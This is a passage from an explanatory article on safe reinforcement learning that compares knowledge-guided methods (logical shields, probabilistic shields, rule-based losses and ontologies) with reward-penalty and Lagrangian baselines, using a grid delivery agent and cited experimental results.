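# Testing whether knowledge-guided reinforcement learning is safer than standard methods

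## What is being compared, and what does "safer" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right behaviour. It tries actions, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Trial and error creates a safety problem because the agent may learn the result of a harmful action, such as driving into someone, by taking it.

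Knowledge-guided reinforcement learning tries to keep the agent from having to learn what is dangerous through experience. People write down what they know about danger in a form that both they and a program can read, and the program uses it to change the agent's choices or its training signal. Whether this makes the agent safer than a standard one depends on which standard agent it is compared with and how safety is defined.

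### A delivery agent on a street grid

A delivery agent on a map of square cells might have to carry a parcel to an address across town without entering a cell that holds a pedestrian. At each step it moves left, right, up or down, or stops. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar world for its experiments, on grids of 43 by 43 and 23 by 23 cells. In about half of the runs, it is school time and pedestrians stand on the shortest route, so the agent has to find another way.

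A state is the situation at one step, which in the example means the positions of the agent and the pedestrians. An action is one of the five moves. The reward is the score, here 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent delivers the parcel or runs out of steps. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and it normally gives each action a probability. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. Early in training the policy is close to random, so the agent enters occupied cells about as readily as empty ones.

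The mathematical model behind all this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, a distribution ρ₀ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything that bears on the next one. A standard agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

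J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount makes the agent hurry. With γ = 0.99, a delivery on the 50th step is worth about 0.61 and a delivery on the 100th about 0.37. Pedestrians appear nowhere in the formula. (Ascari and colleagues end an episode at the first violation, which gives even a reward-only agent an indirect reason for care, since it forfeits the delivery. Let the delivery agent carry on after an entry, so that one episode can contain several.)

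A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, a second number that the environment charges for unsafe events and keeps apart from the reward. Let the cost be 1 whenever the agent enters an occupied cell. Then J_C(π) is the expected number of entries per episode, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit, a number that a person chooses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They argued that the "do"s and the "don't"s of a task belong in separate functions, partly because a rule such as not striking a human applies whatever the agent is building or carrying.

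The limit applies to average cost, and agents with the same average can have different violation rates, meaning the share of episodes in which the agent breaks the safety condition at all. Suppose one agent enters a single occupied cell in 10 episodes out of 100, and another enters ten occupied cells in 1 episode out of 100. Both have an average cost of 0.1, but the first has a violation rate of 10% and the second 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robots: a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. However, the probability of at least one entry can never exceed the expected number of entries, so an average limit of 0.1 caps the violation rate at 10%, and the true rate may be far lower.

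There are other ways to write the constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common versions, from a constraint on the average over an episode to one that must hold at every step with probability 1. Two agents that both "satisfy the safety constraint" may therefore have met quite different requirements.

### The standard agents

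The usual baseline is an agent that learns from reward alone, typically through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect a batch of experience and adjusting the network on that batch. For each recorded action, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. PPO limits these changes by clipping the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one. Once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for an action with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for one with a negative advantage, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. With ε at its typical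 value of 0.2, if the agent chose "up" with probability 0.30 and it worked well, there is no gain from raising that probability above 0.36 in the same round. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it.

The simplest way to tell such an agent about pedestrians is to subtract a fixed penalty p from its reward for each entry. *LogiCity* (2024), the city simulator on which Ascari and colleagues built their maps, does this in its main task, with a separate penalty weight for each traffic rule.

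Choosing p is difficult. Say the short route past the school takes 50 steps and leads to 0.3 entries per trip on average, while a detour takes 100 steps and meets nobody. The short route is worth about 0.24 more in discounted reward. A penalty of 0.5 takes off 0.15, so the agent still drives past the school. A penalty of 1 takes off 0.30, so it takes the detour. The agent switches at a penalty of about 0.8 (ignoring the discount on the penalty itself), but a designer has to know both route lengths and the entry rate to calculate this, and those are unknown before training. Ray and colleagues object more generally that nobody can check in advance which penalty corresponds to the safety they want, and that too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe while too large a one may stop it from learning anything. Ascari and colleagues ran into the second problem. On their larger map, an agent without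 a penalty learned to reach the goal, but with a penalty, at any of six sizes from 0.1 to 1, its return was zero.

The Lagrangian baseline turns the problem round. The designer chooses the acceptable cost d, and the training procedure finds the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper by Ray and colleagues, explains it with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision: if the car has too many collisions, raise the fine. In symbols, the agent maximises

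J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

while the weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, changes after each round of training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic update as

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. Take d = 0.1, η = 0.1 and λ = 0 for the delivery agent. It starts on the short route, exceeds the limit by 0.2 entries per episode, and λ climbs by 0.02 a round. After 41 rounds λ stands at 0.82, just past the switching point, and the agent moves to the detour. Now the cost is zero, which is below the limit, so λ sinks by 0.01 a round until the short route pays again.

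Real training is less regular, but Spoor and colleagues describe the same tendency to oscillate. They also describe a common remedy called PID control, which comes from control engineering. It makes λ respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, as well as to the accumulated excess. Neither version guarantees that the agent will meet the limit. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, their agents trained with PID control had an average cost of 27.5 at the end of training, across ten separately trained agents. How to tune these agents well enough for a fair comparison is a separate question.

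Even a Lagrangian agent that works perfectly causes the harm its limit allows. In the example, the best policy within the limit takes the short route on one trip in three and enters an occupied cell once every ten trips on average. An agent whose rules forbid every such entry solves a stricter problem, so some of the difference between the two agents may come from the choice of d.

### Safety knowledge in explicit form

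A trained network may well avoid pedestrians, but nobody can open it and find the sentence that tells it to. Explicit safety knowledge is that sentence, kept outside the network. In English: an action is unsafe if it takes the agent into a cell that holds a pedestrian. In logic:

∀a ∀x: LeadsTo(a, x) ∧ Pedestrian(x) → Unsafe(a)

which reads "for every action a and every cell x, if a leads to x and x holds a pedestrian, then a is unsafe". Ascari and colleagues write essentially this rule in ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, and feed it from sensors that report on the four neighbouring cells. Because a and x are variables, the rule works on any map with any number of pedestrians. A person can read it, dispute it and correct it.

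A shield can use the rule to check actions before the agent takes them, and an ontology can supply the background fact that a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. The same rule can also define a penalty or a cost, as it did in Ascari and colleagues' own Lagrangian baseline, where each violation had a cost of 1. So the "guided" and "standard" agents often both have the knowledge, and the comparison is about the form in which each receives it.

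### Safer when, and by what evidence?

An agent can be dangerous while it learns and harmless afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes this as normal for penalty and constraint methods, which let the agent explore every action and usually settle on a safer policy only after many steps. Ray and colleagues therefore ask for separate figures on the final policy and on unsafe behaviour over the whole of training, but studies often report only one. Ascari and colleagues mainly measure safety by the total number of violations during half a million training steps. In their tuning runs on the larger map, the Lagrangian settings they later used produced 773 violations on average. That figure matters directly if the agent learns on real streets. If it learns in a simulator, the violations hurt nobody, and the public needs to know how the finished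 policy behaves in new episodes.

Evidence also comes in two easily confused kinds. A measured frequency is how often something happened in testing, such as no entries in 1,000 episodes. It does not establish what would happen in the next million. A guarantee is a proof that some event cannot occur, or cannot occur with more than a stated probability, provided that certain assumptions hold. The constrained formulation does not prove that an event cannot occur; *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes its guarantees as only statistical. Krasowski and colleagues write that hard guarantees require a model that covers everything safety-relevant in the real system, including its uncertainties, and that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. A guarantee for the delivery agent would therefore be only as reliable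 as its model of how pedestrians move. For their experiments, Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, which is reasonable on a simulated grid but much harder to justify on a street.

An agent can obey the written rules and still cause harm. In the experiments by Ascari and colleagues, the safety program always treats "stop" as safe. On their smaller map, however, the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever it has just chosen. An agent moving towards a pedestrian can therefore choose "stop", as the program allows, and still end up in the pedestrian's cell.

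The gap between following the rules and preventing harm is sometimes deliberate. Krasowski and colleagues note that practical specifications often require only "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count an unavoidable collision against the agent if someone else caused it. That may be a sensible way to assign blame, but it leaves some injuries uncounted. The gap can also be an oversight, as when rules cover pedestrians but omit dogs. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour, since badly designed cost functions also leave agents unsafe. If the guided agent's own rules also define what counts as a violation, a comparison of agents measures obedience to those rules. A safety test has to count the harm itself, defined independently of the rules under test.

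With those choices made, the quantity of interest is the safety gain:

safety gain = baseline's rate of harm − guided agent's rate of harm

on the same tasks and at a stated level of task success. If the baseline harms someone in 12 episodes out of 100 and the guided agent in 3, and both deliver 90% of their parcels, the gain is 9 percentage points.

The condition about task success is needed because a delivery agent that never left the depot would be the safest, scoring a gain of 12 points while delivering nothing. Milder versions of this problem appear in real results. On the larger map of Ascari and colleagues, PPO with a shield that looked one step ahead had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Across 18 simulated robot tasks in the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, the Lagrangian version of PPO had 2.6% of plain PPO's excess over the cost limit, but only 24% of its return.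 Some of that lost return presumably comes from going round hazards, and some may come from the agent learning to do less. The harm figures alone cannot separate the two.

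## How do logical rules keep a learning agent from unsafe actions?

The pedestrian rule from the delivery example affects the agent's behavior only when some component applies it. A shield applies it at every step, checking the action the policy chooses before the agent takes it, so it can stop even the first unsafe move. Other methods use the rule only during training, by changing the agent's reward or its loss (the quantity that training minimizes). These methods can make unsafe moves rarer, but they don't block them after the agent is deployed.

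### Planning ahead with an automaton and a game

Checking the next cell is enough for an agent that can stop immediately. If the delivery agent were a van that needed three cells to brake, the check would come too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a shield that plans ahead.

People have to supply a safety specification and an abstraction. The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". For the delivery agent, it could be G(¬in occupied cell). The abstraction is a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. It has finitely many states and no probabilities. It must include every response that can happen in reality, though it may also include others.

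Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield comes out of these inputs in four steps:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows events step by step and enters an error state when they break the formula. For the tank, it also keeps count of the seconds since the valve last switched.
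2. The program combines this automaton with the abstraction into a game for two players. At each turn the environment picks an observation and the system then picks an action. The tank's game has 602 states.
3. The program finds the winning region, which contains the states from which the system can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the safe states, removes those where the environment can leave the system without an action that stays inside the set, and repeats this until no more states drop out.
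4. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit is calculated rather than set by hand. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which may add 6 litres while nothing flows out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it commits the system to losing up to 3.

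Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the specification, during training or afterwards, as long as the real environment stays within the abstraction. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. How much freedom the agent has depends on the abstraction. If the van's model let pedestrians appear anywhere at any moment, the shield would have to keep the van parked.

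In experiments, a simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shields for two small grid worlds took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, which restricts the method to small discrete problems.

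### Blocking actions whose risk is too high

This kind of shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however small the probability. If the agent sometimes slips, as it does on the smaller map of Ascari and colleagues, this may rule out almost every move near a pedestrian. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore blocks actions according to their risk.

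They first observe how the other movers behave in small training scenes and turn the counts into probabilities. With these they build a Markov decision process that contains only what bears on safety, such as everyone's position, and leaves out the rewards. In their experiments this model was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one. A model checker, which is software that computes the probabilities of events in such a model, then gives each action a value val(s, a). This is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state after taking a in s, if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows the action if

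δ · val(s, a) ≤ the lowest value of any action in s

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the safest action carries a risk of 0.01. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows risks up to 0.02, and with δ = 0.1 it allows risks up to 0.1. Setting δ to 1 leaves only the safest actions, and setting it to 0 blocks nothing. Because the test is relative, at least one action always passes, even where every action is dangerous. It also means that if some action has no risk at all, any δ above 0 blocks every action that has some.

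The threshold can be absolute instead. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it allows only those within a small margin of the safest. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a tool that does this sort of calculation for every action in every state, then allows or blocks each one. In one of its test worlds, tiles next to lava make the agent slip with probability 0.1, and the chosen threshold determines how far from the lava the shield keeps the agent.

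Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Each action's risk is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent may take the full permitted risk again at the next step. If it takes an independent 1% risk of harm at each of 100 steps, the probability of harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for this reason, δ-shields do not guarantee any overall level of safety. They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the overall probability of harm and leave unchanged every policy that already meets that limit.

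The proof uses a small example, restated here with streets. Suppose the agent enters East Street or West Street with equal probability, each street offers one reckless move that always ends in harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. A policy that is reckless in only one of the streets meets the limit, while a policy that is reckless in both always causes harm. The shield observes only the street the agent is in, so it must either allow the reckless move in both streets, which breaks the limit, or block it in at least one, which interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

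Heck and colleagues respond with shields that account for the episode's history. Their optimistic shield adds up the risk already taken and allows only the safest actions once the total passes the limit. Its guarantee is weak, and in their tests it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it cannot observe, and in practice it allowed the same actions as a shield that allows no risk. A third design starts from a safe shield and uses logged histories to gradually permit more actions. It stays within the overall risk limit but can need a very large number of histories.

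All these calculations require the transition probabilities, which people seldom know. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a set of possible probabilities from data and builds the shield for the worst case in that set. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar with a fixed set of recordings. The resulting guarantee combines a confidence level for the learned model with a limit on the probability of harm. For example, the probability of harm might be at most 1%, with 95% confidence in the learned model.

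### Reweighting actions with a probabilistic logic shield

A threshold treats a risk just below it and a risk just above it as different in kind. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, drop the threshold and change the probability of every action in proportion to its safety. If π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, the shielded policy is

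π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s)

where P(safe | s, a) is the probability that the action is safe, and P_π(safe | s) is the average of these probabilities under the policy:

P_π(safe | s) = Σ_a P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s)

By Bayes' rule, π⁺(a | s) is the probability that the policy took action a, given that the step turned out to be safe.

The safety probabilities come from a program in ProbLog, the language Ascari and colleagues used to write the pedestrian rule. The program contains the policy's current action probabilities, the sensor readings with their probabilities, and the safety rules. In an example by Yang and colleagues, a car's sensor readings give a 0.8 probability that an obstacle is ahead, and a rule sets the probability of a crash at 0.9 if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

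For example, the delivery agent might reach a corner where its sensors report a pedestrian on the left with probability 0.8 and one above with probability 0.1. Stopping is always safe, but the policy favours going left because it has learned that the address is in that direction.

| Action | Policy π | P(safe) | Product | Shielded policy π⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
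| Up | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Stop | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The products sum to 0.57, the probability that the original policy makes a safe move. Dividing each product by 0.57 gives the last column. Under the shielded policy, the probability of a safe move rises to 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.47 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 1.0, or about 0.81.

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original in any state. If p is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, then the original policy's safety is E[p] and the shielded policy's is E[p²] / E[p]. Since E[p²] is never smaller than E[p]², the shielded policy's safety is at least E[p]. The improvement equals the variance of p divided by its mean, so the shield helps most where the actions differ widely in safety and has no effect where all are equally dangerous.

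The guarantee is relative. In the example, the shielded agent still enters an occupied cell with probability 0.19, mostly because it goes left 18% of the time. A shield that blocked "left" entirely would reduce this probability to 0.06. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), to the training. The loss is zero for a policy that is certain to be safe and about 0.21 at the corner. A weight α sets how much it counts relative to reward. Since the program computes the safety of every action, the network can also learn that "left" is dangerous without going left.

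This shield requires less advance knowledge than a model-based one because people have to supply only the rules and a sensor for each fact the rules mention, not a full model of the street. Yang and colleagues prove that training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state. Otherwise, the guarantee is only as reliable as the program's safety probabilities.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a star-collecting game, a version of Pac-Man and a car-racing game, with five seeds for each agent and 600,000 training steps. With perfect sensors, their agent committed 50.2% fewer violations than PPO and 25.7% fewer than an agent whose shield simply rejected unsafe actions. The PPO agent had no safety sensors, so the 50.2% reflects both the rules and the extra information. The 25.7% is better evidence for reweighting because the rejecting shield had the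 same sensors and rules. However, Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each game to give the fewest violations. Outright rejection did worse than no shield in the racing game, where the agent left the track 18% more often than plain PPO. The sensors in that game detected grass beside the track but took no account of the car's momentum.

Looking further ahead reduces violations but requires much more computation. In Pac-Man, going from one step of look-ahead to three reduced the normalised violation score from 0.82 to 0.57, while the logical circuit that computes the probabilities grew from a size of 116 to 8,246. At four steps it reached 373,676, and one evaluation took 27 seconds. Ascari and colleagues instead look further ahead by shielding options, which are courses of action lasting several steps.

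### Replacing, projecting and masking

Designers who want to exclude unsafe actions altogether must still choose what the agent does instead. Krasowski and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into replacement, projection and masking. Suppose that at the same corner, a safety check has ruled out "left" and verified only "up" and "stop".

Replacement lets the agent choose freely and substitutes a safe action if the choice fails the check. The substitute can be a fixed fallback, such as "stop", or a random choice among the safe actions. A fixed fallback takes the least computation because the system has to verify only the agent's choice and one alternative.

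Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. This is the probabilistic logic shield's formula with every safety probability set to 0 or 1. Masking requires checking every action in each state, and if the check can verify only one or two as safe, the agent has little left to explore.

| Method | Left | Up | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
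| Original policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Replacement, always "stop" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Replacement, random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. It suits actions that are quantities, such as speeds or steering angles. If the agent chooses 2 metres per second and anything up to 1.4 is safe, projection reduces the speed to 1.4. Moves on a grid have no natural distance between them, since neither "up" nor "stop" is obviously closer to "left". One common way to define the safe range is a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe states. Another is model predictive control, which searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a region where the machine can stay safe indefinitely, and keeps the previous sequence as a backup. Projection also affects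 exploration, because every speed above 1.4 becomes exactly 1.4 and the agent spends much of its training at the edge of what is safe.

With replacement and projection, the agent may choose one action and the system execute another, and the training procedure has to decide which to record. Say the agent chose "left" and the shield made it stop. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording this:

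- **The chosen action with the reward that followed.** The record shows that "left" did no harm, so the policy may go on choosing it.
- **The chosen action with a penalty.** The policy learns to avoid "left", without anyone having been put at risk.
- **The executed action with its reward.** The record is accurate about what happened, but PPO is built to learn from actions that its own current policy chose. Algorithms that can learn from another policy's choices cope better.
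- **Both the penalised choice and the executed action.** The agent gets two lessons from one step.

Masking avoids the problem for discrete actions because the agent chooses from the masked list and the system executes that choice. The training update still has to use the masked probabilities. Yang and colleagues explain that if the shield selects the actions but the update treats them as draws from the unshielded policy, training may settle on an inferior policy even when the safety information is perfect.

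The choice of record also affects how the agent behaves once the shield is removed. Alshiekh and colleagues, whose shield can either mask unsafe actions or replace them, warn that a replacement shield has to stay on after training. An agent that is not penalized for unsafe choices has no reason to give them up, and even a penalized agent may not. A safety figure for such an agent therefore means little unless readers know whether the shield was active during the test.

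More feedback per step can speed up learning. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank up to three actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. A single step could then produce up to four updates. On their larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the shortest path. However, Krasowski and colleagues, whose benchmark favoured replacement, found that adding a penalty improved training, so the best choice probably depends on the task and the algorithm.

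### Rules that act only during training

Besides triggering a fixed penalty, breaking a rule can immediately end the training episode. Both methods require the rule and a way to detect violations, but not a model of the environment. Neither guarantees that any particular action is safe.

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, tested both versions as baselines for their own method. One agent lost 1,000 points for every unsafe step, and the other's training episodes ended at a violation. In a task where a simulated quadcopter had to reach a goal and keep out of a forbidden region, the penalised agent succeeded in 15% of test episodes and the early-termination agent in 2.5%. The second figure reveals little about safety, because the early-termination agent also failed the two tasks that had no forbidden region. The penalised agent succeeded in more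 than 90% of episodes on those two tasks, so the safety rule does seem to explain its low score on the task with a forbidden region. However, the figures do not separate collisions from failures to reach the goal.

#### Rewarding predicted compliance: System III

Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), in *System III*, reward the agent for obeying a rule in first-order logic, the kind of logic that can speak of "every pedestrian" or "some exit". One of their rules says that the agent must keep at least a minimum distance from every hazard. During training, a second neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The program checks the rule on the predicted state and adds 1 to the reward if the state satisfies it, and 0 if it does not:

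r = r_environment + r_constraint

Rewards of this size can distort the task. With γ = 0.99, a delivery agent that stood still forever would collect about 100 points for compliance, while a delivery would earn at most 1. In their Safety Gym robot experiments, Barez and colleagues also wrote the goal into the formula, as a limit on the distance to the correct button, and ignored the environment's own reward.

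Averaged over the environments, with three seeds in each, System III scored 0.95 for satisfying the constraints. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO (an older algorithm of the same family) each scored 0.83, and plain PPO scored 0.16. Normalised return was 0.75 for System III, 0.15 for Lagrangian PPO and 0.61 for Lagrangian TRPO. The comparison somewhat favours System III, because it trained directly on satisfying the formula, while the Lagrangian agents had to balance reward against cost.

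System III needs only the rule and a way to evaluate it on a state, since it learns its own model of what happens next. It cannot guarantee safety, because the prediction network is unreliable early in training, and even when the network correctly predicts harm, System III only withholds a reward and does not stop the action.

#### Adding temporal logic to the loss

*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from recorded behaviour and never act during training. The agents are Decision Transformers and Trajectory Transformers, networks that predict the next item in a sequence of states, actions and rewards, much as a language model predicts the next word. These networks imitate the recorded behaviour, including any that is unsafe.

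The safety rule is a formula in a version of linear temporal logic for sequences that end. A program turns it into an automaton and then into a smoothed form through which the training procedure can compute gradients. During training, the network generates complete sequences, and the smoothed automaton estimates the probability P̂ that they satisfy the formula. The logic loss is −log P̂, which is about 0.69 when half of the sequences comply and 0.11 when 90% do. The total loss is

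L = α · L_logic + (1 − α) · L_data

where L_data measures how badly the network predicts the recordings, and α is a weight between 0 and 1.

Ansarifard and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 0.8, with three runs each, on a grid with bombs and goal cells. They used two formulas: G(¬bomb), which means "never enter a bomb cell", and G(¬bomb) ∧ F(goal), which also requires the agent to reach a goal.

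| Network and formula | α | Satisfied formula | Reached goal | Hit bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, either formula | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, either formula | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs | 0 | 35.3% | 1.8% | 64.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs | 0.8 | 49.9% | 2.7% | 47.0% |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs and reach goal | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 64.7% |
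| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs and reach goal | 0.1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 65.0% |

Weights up to 0.4 made no difference to the Decision Transformer, which always hit a bomb. At 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and it needed a weight of 0.8 to do both. The jump from complete failure to complete success suggests that each trained network kept to much the same route, so the 100% success rate may reflect little more than one good path on one map. For the Trajectory Transformer, the gains were modest and the best weight differed between the formulas. Under the more demanding formula, the agent hit bombs slightly more often than it did without the formula.

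The method requires the formula and a way to translate recorded states into the formula's symbols. Unlike a shield, it can also express requirements that something eventually happen. After training, though, the logic is no longer used, and there is no guarantee about what the network does.

### Learning the filter or its symbols

Some methods block actions at every step, as a shield does, but learn part of what the shield needs. In Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, which Manganaris and colleagues compared with the penalised quadcopter, the agent learns which actions to block. A program translates the task's formula into an automaton and extracts the safety condition for each stage of the task. A number, such as the distance to an obstacle, measures how well a state meets the condition and becomes negative when the agent breaks it. One network estimates the lowest value this number will reach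 after each action, and another estimates the reward. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated minimum is above zero.

The quadcopter succeeded in 95% of test episodes with this method. When Manganaris and colleagues trained the network to predict the usual sum of future costs instead of the minimum, average success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. The designer supplies the formula and a numerical measure for each of its symbols, but no model of the environment. The proof of safety holds only for problems with finitely many states, and only in the limit of infinite training. Until the network has learned what is dangerous, the filter lets dangerous actions through.

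In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026), people write the rules and the system learns their grounding, the link between a symbol such as "pedestrian on the left" and what the sensors report. The rules include a precondition for each action, which must hold before the agent may take it, and constraints on which descriptions of the world are possible. For example, in a Sudoku made of handwritten digits, an agent may place a 1 only if the row and column do not already contain one, and no cell can hold both a 1 and a 2.

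At each step, a neural network turns the image into probabilities over symbolic descriptions. A logical circuit gives every impossible description a probability of zero. The program picks the most probable description, checks each action's precondition against it, and masks the actions whose preconditions aren't met. Han and colleagues train the network without labeling the digits in the image. They use a single yes-or-no label per step, which records whether the states before and after the move obeyed the constraints.

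The experiment tested the method on 16 puzzles, with five seeds each, and measured the share of training episodes in which the agent broke a constraint. The puzzles involved solving Sudokus, colouring graphs and placing chess queens so that none attacks another.

| Puzzle | PPO | Lagrangian PPO | Probabilistic logic shield | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 2 × 2 | 14.9% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
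| Ten queens | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Sudoku from images, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

These violations are illegal moves in puzzles, and a single illegal move makes the whole episode count as a violation, so the figures of 100% are less alarming than they look. None of the puzzles involves physical danger or anything else that moves. The learned mask does not guarantee safety, because it excludes actions that break a precondition in the most probable description, which may be wrong. Han and colleagues report more violations early in training, before the network has learned its symbols, so a delivery agent trained this way would hit some pedestrians while learning to recognize them.

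To test what the written preconditions contribute, Han and colleagues trained their agent and Lagrangian PPO on the same single illegal move. Lagrangian PPO, which was penalized for the violation, became less likely to repeat that move. The agent with the preconditions became less likely to make that move and three others, because the rules implied that the others were illegal for the same reason.

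## What does an ontology add to a list of rules?

A list of rules might forbid putting forks, foil and steel bowls in a running microwave but fail to cover metal saucepans because nobody listed them. An ontology is meant to close such gaps by describing the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, so that a program can work out that a rule applies to an object even if the rule doesn't name it.

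### A rule that covers a pot it never names

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, built an ontology of kitchen hazards for a simulated household robot. They wrote it in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard format that general-purpose reasoning programs can process. An OWL ontology has classes, or kinds of things, such as Microwave and Pot, and properties, or relations, such as "contains" and "has material". Facts such as "Pot 1 is a pot" and "Microwave 1 contains Pot 1" apply these classes and properties to particular objects.

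One of the safety rules takes the form of a class definition, slightly simplified here:

UnsafeMicrowaveUse ≡ Microwave ⊓ ∃hasState.On ⊓ ∃contains.(∃hasMaterial.Metal)

The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "some", so the definition reads "an unsafe microwave use is any microwave that is on and contains something made of metal". The ontology also states that every pot is made of metal, but no statement in it mentions pots and microwaves together.

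In the example, the robot plans to heat a pot in seven steps. It picks up the pot in step 2, puts it in the microwave in step 5 and turns the microwave on in step 7. Before the robot moves, a program simulates the plan on a copy of the facts. After each step, a reasoner, which is software that derives what follows from the facts and definitions, looks for members of any unsafe class. The first six steps pass. After the seventh, the reasoner can derive the danger:

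1. Microwave 1 is on, because of step 7.
2. Microwave 1 contains Pot 1, because of step 5.
3. Pot 1 is a pot and every pot is made of metal, so Pot 1 is made of metal.
4. Microwave 1 therefore belongs to the class UnsafeMicrowaveUse.

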